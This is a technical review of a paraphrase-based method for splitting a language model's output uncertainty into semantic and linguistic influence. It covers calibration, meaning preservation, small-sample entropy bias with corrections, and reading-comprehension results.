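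The eight target scores are 5, 20, 40, 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. The prompts describe a reader instead of giving the score, because GPT-3.5-turbo cannot be relied on to have learned the formula. The prompt for 40 specifies a paraphrase at US college level that "should be difficult to read", and the prompt for 65 specifies plain English that 13- to 15-year-olds can easily understand. The prompts include no instruction to preserve facts, tone or sentiment beyond the word "paraphrase".

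For sentiment classification, Wang and colleagues used only seven levels. They dropped the hardest level because none of the original reviews fell into it. They also limited each sentiment dataset to 500 texts to reduce the cost of paraphrasing.

Farajidizaji and colleagues tested prompts for paraphrasing at eight reading levels on 4,724 passages. GPT-3.5-turbo usually got the order of the levels right, with an average rank correlation of 0.875 between the target and actual scores. However, only 23.1% of its paraphrases landed in the intended band, compared with 12.5% for copying the original eight times. Running each paraphrase through the same prompt again raised the figure to just 24.2%. The prompts therefore produce a range of reading levels, but not the eight they describe.

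The paraphrases of a difficult text also tended to be more difficult than those of an easy text, even when the target was the same. Wang and colleagues saw this in their own paraphrases but considered the range acceptable. If a feature of the original wording survives in all the paraphrases, the calculation counts its effect as semantic influence. For example, if angry reviewers write long sentences and the paraphrases keep them fairly long, a classifier that responds to sentence length will appear to respond to meaning.

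A paraphrase can also cause the opposite error if it changes the meaning, because the effect of that change is then counted as linguistic influence. Farajidizaji and colleagues found that the more a paraphrase changed the reading level, the less similar it was in meaning to the original.

### Why the probabilities need calibration

All the entropies come from the model's own probabilities, which are often too extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that advances in design and training had made neural networks more accurate but their probabilities less reliable. It recommended temperature scaling, which Wang and colleagues use, as the simplest remedy and often the most effective.

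*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who used an equivalent adjustment in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little.

In the two-review example, a temperature of 2 would change the four positive probabilities from 0.95, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.81, 0.70, 0.33 and 0.25. The semantic influence would fall from 0.318 to 0.114 nats and the linguistic influence from 0.012 to 0.006, but the semantic share would fall only from 96% to 95%. This fits Wang and colleagues' stated reason for calibrating, which is to make the absolute values meaningful.

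Shares can change more at low temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, the classifier becomes certain that both paraphrases of A are positive and both paraphrases of B are negative, so the linguistic influence disappears and the semantic share reaches 100%. An extremely confident model can therefore seem insensitive to wording as long as no paraphrase changes its label.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature always increases the entropy of an output, unless the probabilities are already equal. They also prove that, within a wider family of linear adjustments, only temperature scaling always preserves the model's chosen answer. Calibration by temperature therefore doesn't change the flip rate (the fraction of inputs for which an edit changes the chosen answer). The method also works without the raw scores, since the logarithms of the probabilities give the same result.

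The usual way to choose the temperature is to make the correct labels in a set of test examples as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues use another common method, which matches average confidence to accuracy. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) study this rule in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*. Average confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises, so only one temperature satisfies the rule. In eight tests on image classifiers, the two methods gave temperatures that differed by at most 0.14, for example 2.14 and 2.28. The choice between them probably matters little for text classifiers too, although these tests did not include any.

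A model's probabilities can match the averages even when individual ones are wrong, for example if it is overconfident on short reviews and underconfident on long ones. Calibration may matter more for newer language models than it did for the classifiers of 2024. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make them less so.

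### Clarifications instead of paraphrases

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same subtraction to test whether a question is ambiguous, such as "Who is the president of this country?" A language model generates clarifications, such as that the country is the US, and adds each one to the question. The answering model then gives an output for each clarified version.

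Let $x$ be the original question and $Z$ a random clarification. The entropy of the average output splits into

$$H(Y|x) = I(Y;Z|x) + \mathbb{E}_z[H(Y|x,z)]$$

Suppose two clarifications, one for the US and one for France, are equally likely, and the model is certain of a different president in each case. The average output is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The separate outputs have no entropy, so all 0.693 nats come from the ambiguity. If the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, the clarifications make no difference and all the entropy is in the second term.

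For a single text, the first term has the same formula as the text's contribution to linguistic influence. But paraphrases are supposed to keep the same meaning, unlike clarifications, which are supposed to pick out different ones.

The method's results depend heavily on the quality of the clarifications. Hou and colleagues tested it on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels ambiguous questions. They sampled ten answers from GPT-3.5-turbo for each version of a question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used each group's frequency as its probability. With clarifications from GPT-4, an ambiguous question scored higher than an unambiguous one 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the dataset's own clarifications and the same calculation, the figure was 89.8%.

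Clarifications and paraphrases can be hard to tell apart. Hou and colleagues asked a language model to paraphrase school maths problems and make them easier to understand. In one problem, John spent 6 hours boating and half as long swimming on his holiday, and watched three two-hour shows. The next sentence begins "This was 30% of the time he spent", and the task is to work out how long he spent sightseeing, which took up 40% of his time. The answer is 20 hours if "this" means all the activities so far, but 8 hours if it means only the shows. A paraphrase that makes the problem clearer has to settle on one of these readings, which makes it a clarification. Wang and colleagues' method would count the resulting difference in answers as linguistic influence.

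Researchers also disagree about what to call the variation between outputs. Many papers on model uncertainty distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the input or the data. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) treats variation across models as epistemic and variation across clarifications as aleatoric, and sets out the formulas for the two together. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls variation across paraphrases epistemic, on the grounds that a well-calibrated model should give similar outputs for all of them.

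Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, also use paraphrases but call the variation "input ambiguity". They generate five paraphrases of a question, get one answer to each, and calculate the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning.

| Source | What varies | Name for the variation in outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | Clarifications | Aleatoric uncertainty |
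| *Mapping from Meaning* | Paraphrases | Epistemic uncertainty |
| Taparia and colleagues | Paraphrases | Input ambiguity |
| Wang and colleagues | Paraphrases | Linguistic influence |

"Input ambiguity" is a misleading name for the score when the question is clear. Taparia and colleagues give the example "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?", which scores 0.72 even though the exact date leaves little room for a second reading. They suggest that a high score may call for a clarifying question, but asking one would not help when a model gives different answers to different wordings of a clear question.

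*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) raises a different objection to the clarification formula, that it gives one figure for the whole input without showing which part is responsible. Hou and colleagues partly avoid this by clarifying one part of a prompt at a time, such as the instruction or the question. Similarly, in reading comprehension, Wang and colleagues paraphrase the passage but not the questions. Their measure of linguistic influence therefore covers only the passage's wording, and any effect of the questions' wording is counted in the question's influence.

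## Do paraphrases keep the meaning fixed?

Ideally, the different wordings of a text would come straight from its meaning. Someone would take the content $s$ of a film review and draw at random from all the ways people might express it, following a distribution $P(x|s)$. Nobody can observe $s$, so Wang and colleagues give a language model one existing wording $\tilde{x}$ and assume that

$$P_{\text{LLM}}(x|\tilde{x}) \approx P(x|s)$$

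Using paraphrases to separate meaning from wording assumes that every paraphrase has the same content as the original, and that the paraphrases vary about as much as people's own wordings would. A paraphraser that only ever replaced one word might preserve the content perfectly, but it would make the linguistic influence look too small.

### Exact synonyms are rare

Many linguists would reject the first assumption, that paraphrases keep the meaning fixed. In *The principle of contrast*, a work on how children learn language, Clark (1987) writes, "Every two forms contrast in meaning." "Autumn" and "fall" belong to different dialects, "die" and "pop off" differ in formality, and "slim" is kinder than "skinny". Grammar also makes a difference. "Jan taught Rob French" suggests that Rob learned some French, whereas "Jan taught French to Rob" leaves this open. Clark accepts that two terms may be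 interchangeable in many contexts, but not in all.

According to Leclercq's *No equivalence*, linguists have held versions of this view since at least 1897. In one influential version, two constructions with different syntax can match in semantic meaning or in pragmatic function (roughly, what a speaker conveys by choosing that form), but not both. This version is easier to reconcile with the paraphrase method, because it allows two wordings to have the same semantic meaning as long as they differ in something like emphasis.

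Computational linguists usually accept approximate synonymy. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) use the term *quasi-paraphrases* for texts that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They count "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" as a pair, although the second is less flattering. They list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases, and two people judged ten sentence pairs for each kind. The table gives some of Bhagat and Hovy's examples, with the acceptance rate for each kind of change.

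| Change | Illustration | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out repeated words | "Chris can run fast, too" → "Chris can, too" | 100% |
| Synonym | "bought" → "acquired" | 95% |
| Approximate number | "32 miles from here" → "around 30 minutes from here" | 95% |
| Modality | "wants to boost" → "hopes to boost" | 80% |
| Implied result | "is in talks to buy" → "bought" | 70% |
| Device in place of its user | "The pilot took off" → "The plane took off" | 30% |

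Some changes with high acceptance rates could ruin an exam question. For example, if a question asks how far away Disneyland is, "30 minutes" cannot replace "32 miles".

One reply is that a paraphrase only has to keep what matters to the task. Bhagat and Hovy expect the useful kinds of paraphrase to depend on the application. For a question about how many students fit on a bus, "seat" and "cram in" are interchangeable. They are not interchangeable for a sentiment classifier, though "autumn" and "fall" are. The equation for semantic and linguistic influence holds for any grouping of texts, so researchers can define $S$ as the content that matters to the task, in which case Clark's principle is not a problem.

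Someone has to decide what a paraphrase must preserve. If that meant whatever changes the model's answer, the linguistic influence would be zero by definition. The standard has to come from outside the model, for example from the answer a careful reader would give. The paraphraser would then need to be given the task, but in Wang and colleagues' reading experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo received the passage and a target reading level without the questions.

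### When a detail disappears

The prompt for the easiest reading level specifies a text that "an average 11-year old student" can easily understand. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The museum planned to reopen in March, but a flooded basement delayed the work until late May." This could reasonably be simplified to "The museum had a flood. It opened again in spring." The simpler version is true and easy to read, but it no longer contains the answer to a question about whether the museum reopened in March or May.

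Suppose seven of the eight paraphrases keep the month, and the model gives "May" a probability of 90% on each of them and 50% on the eighth. The average probability is 85%, which has an entropy of 0.423 nats, and the eight separate entropies average 0.371 nats. The difference of 0.052 nats counts as linguistic influence, even though the model gave the same output for all seven wordings that kept the month, and lower confidence was reasonable for the one that didn't.

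The chain rule shows where such errors go. Let $G$ be the original text that a paraphrase came from, and let $S'$ be the content that the paraphrase actually has. What the method measures as linguistic influence is $I(Y;X|G)$, which splits into

$$I(Y;X|G) = I(Y;S'|G) + I(Y;X|G,S')$$

The first term on the right is the effect of changes in meaning among the paraphrases of one text, and the second is the effect of wording alone. In the museum example, they are 0.052 nats and zero. Neither term can be negative, so changes in meaning can only add to the measured linguistic influence. Moving the first term to the semantic side, where it belongs, would raise the semantic share.

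Wang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing probably changes the meaning somewhat, and that the linguistic influence includes the effect of this change.

However, a detail missing from all eight paraphrases has no such effect. If every version said "in spring", the model would give "May" a 50% probability each time, so the linguistic influence would be zero. The results would apply to a vaguer passage than the one in the exam.

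### What similarity scores miss

Wang and colleagues check their paraphrases with three automatic measures. The first, BERTScore, uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. A high score suggests the two texts have similar meanings. But the passages in RACE++ average 278 words, so leaving out the name of a month would hardly affect the score. Replacing "May" with "March" might affect it even less, since the words appear in similar contexts.

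The second measure is the word error rate, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the original. Wang and colleagues want a high rate, as evidence that the wording changed. This measure cannot detect a change in meaning, since a passage about volcanoes would also have a high word error rate compared with one about museums. The museum paraphrase could do well on both measures and still make the question unanswerable.

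The third measure represents each whole text as a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how far apart the embeddings are. Wang and colleagues compare the spread of different texts in a dataset, which they call semantic diversity, with the spread of the paraphrases of one text, which they call linguistic diversity.

| Dataset | Average words | Spread of different texts | Spread of one text's paraphrases |
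| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE++ (exam passages) | 278 | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 226 | 0.084 | 0.023 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 74 | 0.135 | 0.037 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 20 | 0.145 | 0.087 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | 17 | 0.149 | 0.081 |

Wang and colleagues take the smaller spread among paraphrases than among different passages as a sign that their system is sensible. This test is easy to pass, because different passages are usually about different subjects. A paraphrase can stay on the subject and still lose the fact needed to answer a question. The name "linguistic diversity" also assumes that the paraphrases keep the meaning fixed, but the figure would rise if they changed it.

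The results for short texts are less reassuring. In SST-2, the embeddings of one review's paraphrases are 60% as spread out as those of different reviews, compared with 16% for passages in RACE++. Replacing one word may change the embedding of a 20-word review more than that of a longer passage. It may also change the meaning more, because a short review has few other words that convey the same opinion.

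Accuracy is another check, because the correct answer should not change if the meaning stays the same. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy on every dataset that Wang and colleagues tested, for example from 86.0% to 82.9% on RACE++. Some paraphrases may have lost information that the model needed. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that machine-written paraphrases are a different kind of text from the datasets' original passages. Their explanation is plausible, because they trained their main reading model on RACE++ passages.

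A model's trouble with an unfamiliar style is an effect of wording and belongs in the linguistic influence, but the effect of a missing fact does not. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by also training the model on paraphrases, which would make the style familiar but would not restore a missing month. A small fall in accuracy can also hide many changed answers, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong.

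### Asking judges

A more direct check is to ask a person or another language model whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) used two language models to judge 250 paraphrases written by Claude. Each was a paraphrase of a profile made up of one person's tweets. GPT-4.1 rejected 6 of them (2.4%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 20 (8.0%), so the measured error rate depended heavily on the judge.

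Even low failure rates matter when each text has eight paraphrases. If failures were independent, about 18% of texts would have at least one bad paraphrase at a rate of 2.4%, and about 49% would at a rate of 8.0%. Wang and colleagues used an older paraphraser on different material, so their rate could be quite different.

Judges may also be too lenient. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models often accepted paraphrases that had become very long or abstract, sometimes almost like riddles. This was partly because the usual definition of a paraphrase, another expression of the same meaning, was too broad for reliable automatic judging. The remedies included giving the judge a more detailed instruction and filtering out paraphrases too distant in meaning from the original.

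*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a more specific test for reworded questions. The judge must decide whether the two versions are interchangeable in the same context and whether they carry the same assumptions. This partly avoids Clark's objection, because the two questions need not be interchangeable in every context.

Simple rules can catch certain kinds of error in paraphrases. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a program that rejects any paraphrase of a maths problem whose numbers differ from the original's and requests another. This check would catch a change from 23 to 25, but not one from "late May" to "spring" or from "before" to "after".

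Human checks of paraphrases tend to be small. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), fluent speakers checked 20 reworded answer options per language. One English question asked which two terms describe weather, and the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" was paraphrased as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators pointed out that the question asked for two terms and the paraphrase no longer gave them. Noticing this requires reading the option together with the question.

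The most useful audit for reading comprehension would therefore be to have people answer the exam questions from the paraphrased passages. Researchers could then separate the paraphrases that still support the right answer from those that don't, and estimate how much of the linguistic influence comes from lost meaning.

### Twenty-six kinds of rewording

Linguistic influence combines the effects of every kind of rewording in one number. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, tested the kinds separately. They reworded the instructions for 120 tasks, such as summarising a text or classifying its sentiment, in 26 ways each, using a version of GPT-3.5-turbo trained for the purpose. The 26 types fall into six families, including morphology (the forms of words), lexicon (the choice of words) and syntax. Five models with 7 billion to 104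 billion parameters then did the tasks, with 3.24 million combinations of instruction and example in all.

Lexical changes produced the largest median gain in performance, 1.26%, followed by syntactic changes at 1.19%. Across all types of change, the median gain was 1.16% and the median loss 0.87%. Some effects were much larger. On summarisation, morphological changes raised the score of the largest model, Command R+, by 23.6% but lowered the scores of two small models by about 16%. No type of change helped consistently across tasks. A measured linguistic influence therefore depends on the model and the mix of rewordings, as well as the texts.

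Wahle and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. Performance had almost no correlation with changes in an instruction's length, vocabulary or word order. They compared the instructions with a web collection of 350 billion tokens and found no evidence that the better rewordings were closer to likely training text.

Changes in meaning are harder to rule out. One successful rewording replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. Wahle and colleagues present this as a more precise choice of words, but the new wording also lists the permitted answers. In another case, the paraphraser removed context that seemed unnecessary. Some of the gains and losses may therefore come from added or missing information. Wahle and colleagues also note that their paraphraser sometimes confused one type of change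 with another, which makes the results for individual types less certain.

### Do paraphrases carry the same information?

A separate dispute concerns the probability a language model assigns to the text itself. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Human translators had written two as ordinary translations and two as paraphrases that departed as far as possible from those translations. If probability depended only on meaning, the four versions of each sentence should have been about equally probable.

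Poelman and de Lhoneux compared English sentences with multiple German versions. For about half the sentences, some German versions were easier to predict than the English and others were harder. German as a whole appeared easier to predict than English when they chose the easiest version of every sentence, and harder when they chose the hardest. They conclude that keeping the meaning constant does not remove the effect of form.

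*Apples to Apples?* (2026) disputes the expectation that paraphrases should have similar probabilities, arguing that they rarely have identical meanings and carry different amounts of information. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowledge of the rules, while "Can you play chess?" can also be about whether there is a board or whether playing would be socially acceptable. A repeat of the experiment used only the ordinary translations and summed the scores over whole sentences. English was then easier to predict whichever German translations were chosen, and the ranking became stable at around 500 sentences. *Apples to Apples?* concedes that including the paraphrases might change this result.

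Neither side's evidence directly tests Wang and colleagues' assumption, because the probability of a text is different from the response to it. A reviewer might write "The film was splendid" or "The film was resplendent". The second is much less probable, but a classifier could give both a 95% chance of being positive, in which case the linguistic influence would be zero. Conversely, "The film was good" and "The film was bad" may be about equally probable, but they should receive opposite labels. A rare word can also make a text improbable without adding meaning.

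The chess example still matters for the response because if two paraphrases are slightly different questions, a model may be right to answer them differently, and the method will count the difference as linguistic influence.

The probability of a text also matters for the second assumption, that paraphrases vary as people's own wordings do. In $P(x|s)$, a common way of expressing the same content has more weight than a rare one. Wang and colleagues weight every reading level equally, so a passage rewritten for professionals counts as much as one rewritten for eleven-year-olds, even if hardly anyone would express that content in professional language.

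## How far do the shares depend on which texts and how many are sampled?

Giving every reading level equal weight affects the result because a semantic share depends on the populations of texts and paraphrases as well as on the model. Changing either population can change the share even if the model stays the same.

In the earlier two-review example, the classifier labelled review A positive and review B negative. Suppose the dataset had contained a second favourable review, C, instead of B. Or suppose the paraphraser had produced a wider range of wordings for A and B, which spread each review's outputs further apart without changing their average.

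| Dataset | Positive probabilities | Semantic influence (nats) | Linguistic influence (nats) | Semantic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A: 0.95, 0.85; B: 0.20, 0.10 | 0.318 | 0.012 | 96% |
| Similar reviews | A: 0.95, 0.85; C: 0.85, 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 47% |
| Wider paraphrases | A: 0.99, 0.81; B: 0.24, 0.06 | 0.318 | 0.044 | 88% |

When the reviews are similar, differences in content have little effect on the classifier's output. The effect of wording is about the same as before, but it now makes up more than half of the total. A dataset of only five-star reviews could therefore make a classifier look very sensitive to wording.

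The choice of questions also matters. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write four questions for each RACE++ passage, ranging from easy to very hard, and compared them with the real exam questions. The question's share of the total influence was 57.7% with the exam questions but 45.4% with GPT-4's. GPT-4's questions were fairly easy whatever their intended level, and the model got 96.1% of them right, compared with 84.2% of the exam questions.

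### Why small samples distort the split

Even if everyone agreed on the populations, taking only a few samples from each would distort the split. This happens because entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies.

The entropy of a sample mean is, on average, too low. Suppose a model gives the right option an average probability of 70% over all the questions someone might ask about a passage, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.611 nats. A small sample of questions might average 60% or 80% instead, where the entropies are 0.673 and 0.500 nats. The average of those two entropies is 0.587 nats, which is below the 0.611 nats for the full set of questions.

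Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the exact size of this error for groups of image classifiers. Let $J$ be the true influence of whatever varies within a group, such as the wording of one text. Let $\hat J_K$ be the estimate from $K$ independent samples, $\bar p_K$ their average output and $\mu$ the average over all possible samples. Then

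$$J - \mathbb{E}[\hat J_K] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p_K\,\|\,\mu)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. When the outputs differ only slightly, a KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the average probability. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* uses an expansion of this kind for mutual information. If $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the probability of answer $y$, then

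$$J \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\mu_y}$$

The average of $K$ independent samples has a variance of $\sigma_y^2/K$, so the error is about $J/K$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_K] \approx \frac{K-1}{K}\,J$$

Neither source applies its result to paraphrases or exam questions. The last formula and its uses below are original calculations, not published findings about the method.

The missing influence is added to the variable that defines the groups, which in sentiment classification is the text's content. The total stays the same because it depends only on the average over the whole dataset and the entropies of the separate outputs. With eight paraphrases, the linguistic influence is too low by about an eighth, and the semantic influence is too high by the same absolute amount. A measured semantic share of 90% would be corrected to about 89%.

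Even this small correction may be too large. The formula treats the paraphrases as independent draws, but Wang and colleagues generate exactly one for each reading level. If those levels, equally weighted, are the population of interest, the sample covers all of them, and the only sampling error comes from differences between the paraphrases that the same prompt might produce.

### Four questions per passage

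The error is more serious for questions, because there are fewer of them and they have a larger influence. With four questions per passage, about a quarter of the true question influence is wrongly attributed to the passage. Passages average 4 questions in MCTest, a set of short fictional stories, 3.7 in RACE++ and 5.5 in the Cambridge dataset. The error is slightly larger than these averages imply, because it is greatest for passages with few questions, and a passage with only one contributes nothing to the measured question influence.

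Almost all of the misattributed influence is assigned to the passage's semantic content. Every paraphrase comes with the same questions, so if a passage happens to have four easy questions, they are likely to be easy in all eight versions. Averaging over the versions does not remove this chance effect, so it looks like an effect of what the passage says.

If $f$ is the passage's true share of the total influence and $K$ is the number of questions, the measured share is about $f + (1-f)/K$. With four questions, a true share of 20% would appear as 40%, and a true share of zero would appear as 25%.

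Two toy cases test the formula. Each uses an exam of four independently chosen questions with two options per question. In the first case, the model gives the right option a probability of 80% on half of the possible questions and 60% on the other half. In the second, it is certain of the right option on 19 out of every 20 possible questions and certain of the wrong option on the rest. The last row shows the effect of the jackknife, a correction explained below.

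| | Small differences | Rare failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True question influence (nats) | 0.024 | 0.199 |
| Average estimate from four questions (nats) | 0.018 | 0.106 |
| Fraction of the true influence | 75% | 53% |
| Average estimate after the jackknife (nats) | 0.024 | 0.152 |

The formula predicts 75%, so it works well in the first case and badly in the second. Most samples of four questions contain no failure, so nothing in them shows that one is possible. Christensen and colleagues likewise warn that no single multiplier corrects the error in every case. A strong reading model may be closer to the second case, answering most questions correctly and confidently but occasionally making a confident mistake. More than a quarter of the question influence could then be attributed to the passage.

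Interactions between questions and paraphrases cause an error in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, rewording made one question harder and the other easier, so the effects cancelled and the measured linguistic influence was zero. If the exam had contained only one of those questions, the measured influence would have been 0.102 nats.

A sample of four questions leaves about a quarter of such mixed effects uncancelled. Let $L$ be the effect of rewording on the average over all possible questions, and $M$ the further effect that differs from question to question. For small differences, eight paraphrases and four questions give a measured linguistic influence of about

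$$\frac{7}{8}\left(L + \frac{M}{4}\right)$$

This is too low if $M$ is small and too high if $M$ is more than about 57% of $L$. So for reading comprehension, we can't tell whether the linguistic influence is too high or too low without estimating the interactions.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the number of questions affected their results. They ranked the passages by number of questions, calculated the question's share for different subsets, and found no direct effect. This is evidence against a large error, since the formula predicts a higher question share where there are more questions. But the subsets also contained different passages, so a fairer test would drop questions at random from the same passages.

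### Questions written as a set

The flat result might also have come from how people write exams. The formula assumes independent questions, but a writer may plan a mix of easy and hard ones. The average difficulty of these sets then varies less than it would if the questions were independent, so the passage's share includes less of the questions' influence. Asking four versions of much the same question has the opposite effect.

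Survey researchers have a formula for this kind of dependence, the Kish design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives as $1 + \rho(n-1)$. Here $n$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. Applied to questions, it changes the misplaced fraction from $1/K$ to

$$\frac{1 + \rho(K-1)}{K}$$

With four questions, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the fraction from 25% to 40%, and a correlation of −0.2 would lower it to 10%. Using a single value of $\rho$ for all passages is a simplification. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers the possibility that some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not.

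The correlation in this formula compares a set of questions with the other sets that people could have written for the same passage. Most exams have only one set per passage, so nobody can estimate the correlation from them. If all four questions in a set are hard, the passage may be difficult, or the writer may have wanted a difficult exam. Having several people independently write questions for the same passages would separate these explanations.

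### More samples and better estimates

Adding passages does not remove the error. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) studies calculations that apply a curved function, such as entropy, to an average of samples and then average the results. It shows that, in general, both averages need more and more samples for the estimate to approach the truth. An exam collection with a million passages but only four questions each would give an estimate that is very precise but still wrong. For smooth functions, the paper recommends increasing the number of outer samples (here, texts) in proportion to the square of the number of inner samples (paraphrases), so doubling the paraphrases would call for four times as many texts.

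Adding paraphrases takes little more than computing time, but adding questions requires human writers. Having GPT-4 write them instead would change the population of questions, as the fall from 57.7% to 45.4% shows.

A remedy that takes less computation is to use the existing outputs to estimate what a larger sample would give. *ML-PWS* (2025), a method for measuring information in experimental time series, calculates its estimate at several sample sizes $M$, plots the results against $1/M$ and extends the line to $1/M = 0$, which corresponds to an infinite sample. For exams, one could calculate the influences with two, three and four randomly chosen questions per passage and extrapolate in the same way.

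The jackknife, which Christensen and colleagues use, works on a similar principle. It leaves out each sample in turn to see how the entropy depends on sample size. If $\bar p_{-j}$ is the average without sample $j$, the corrected entropy is

$$\hat H = K\,H(\bar p_K) - \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_j H(\bar p_{-j})$$

The correction needs no more runs of the model. It removes almost all of the error in the first toy case but leaves the estimate at 77% of the true value in the second. Christensen and colleagues warn that it may fail with small samples, especially when the outputs are nearly certain, and that correcting two influences separately does not guarantee an unbiased ratio. A corrected share may therefore still be somewhat wrong.

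### Corrections designed for counts

The best-known corrections address a slightly different problem, estimating entropy from counts, such as how often each of several answers came up. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) describes the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(m-1)/2N$ to the estimated entropy, where $m$ is the number of categories that can occur and $N$ is the number of observations. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) describes the Panzeri–Treves version, which also corrects the entropy within each condition, using the number of outcomes possible in that condition.

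Wang and colleagues' method averages whole probability distributions, which vary much less than single answers. In the first toy case, with two options and four questions, the Miller–Madow correction would add 0.125 nats, about twenty times the actual error of 0.006. The correction would be appropriate only if every output put all its probability on one option.

Count-based corrections are more useful when researchers sample answers from a model and count how often each meaning occurs. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that entropy estimates from ten answers per question were usually too low, partly because some possible meanings never appeared. They adjusted for the unseen meanings and measured the error against an estimate from 100 answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the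 adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 0.68 to 0.45.

These corrections can also fail when the data are sparse. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the Miller–Madow correction pushed some estimates of mutual information as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Paninski shows that with extremely sparse data this correction adds only about half a nat, however large the error is. He also offers another estimator with a guaranteed limit on its worst error.

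### Baselines and intervals

To check whether a measured influence could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the outputs among the passages and repeat the calculation. The shuffled groups have no connection with the passages, so any passage influence that remains comes from the small samples. Neuroscientists use the same method. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* averages 100 shuffles to estimate the error, and counts a cell's information as significant only if the real value exceeds the highest shuffled one.

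Subtracting the shuffled average can overcorrect, though. Shuffling mixes real differences between texts into every group, which makes the groups more varied than the originals. In a large dataset with the same influences as the two-review example and eight paraphrases per text, the shuffled semantic influence would be about an eighth of the total, or 0.041 nats. The actual error would be only an eighth of the linguistic influence, or 0.0015 nats. The shuffled figure is therefore better used as a threshold for detecting an influence than as an amount to subtract.

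An interval for each share is also useful, because another sample of texts would give different shares. Wang and colleagues report their influences without intervals. One way to calculate intervals is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new dataset from the existing one, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. Each draw should keep a passage together with all its questions and paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples groups in this way.

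Treating related questions as separate evidence can make the interval much too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors for accuracy with and without adjusting for questions that share a passage. The adjustment increased the standard error by 10% on the high-school part of RACE, a reading test, but roughly tripled it on DROP, another reading test. The effect on entropies could differ.

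A bootstrap interval shows how much the estimate would vary with other texts, but it does not include the error from having only four questions per passage. Paninski found that standard intervals for entropy can drastically understate the true error, because the estimates may cluster tightly around the wrong value. The estimate therefore needs the jackknife or another correction first, and the bootstrap has to repeat the whole corrected calculation on each resampled dataset.

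## What does reading comprehension show?

For reading comprehension, Wang and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They trained it further on exam questions from RACE++, then tested it on new RACE++ questions and two other datasets: MCTest, the collection of short stories, and the Cambridge dataset (CMCQRD), which contains exams for learners of English from level B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the highest). The model reads the passage, the question and the four options in a single prompt. The output distribution consists of its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to 100%.

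On RACE++, removing questions about exact wording lowered the question's share of the total influence from 57.7% to 56.1%. The main results below exclude these questions and show influences in nats.

| Dataset | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, paraphrases | Question influence | Passage influence | Semantic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCTest | 92.5% | 85.8% | 0.116 | 0.096 | 70.6% |
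| RACE++ | 86.0% | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.131 | 82.5% |
| Cambridge | 79.9% | 69.4% | 0.211 | 0.079 | 83.8% |

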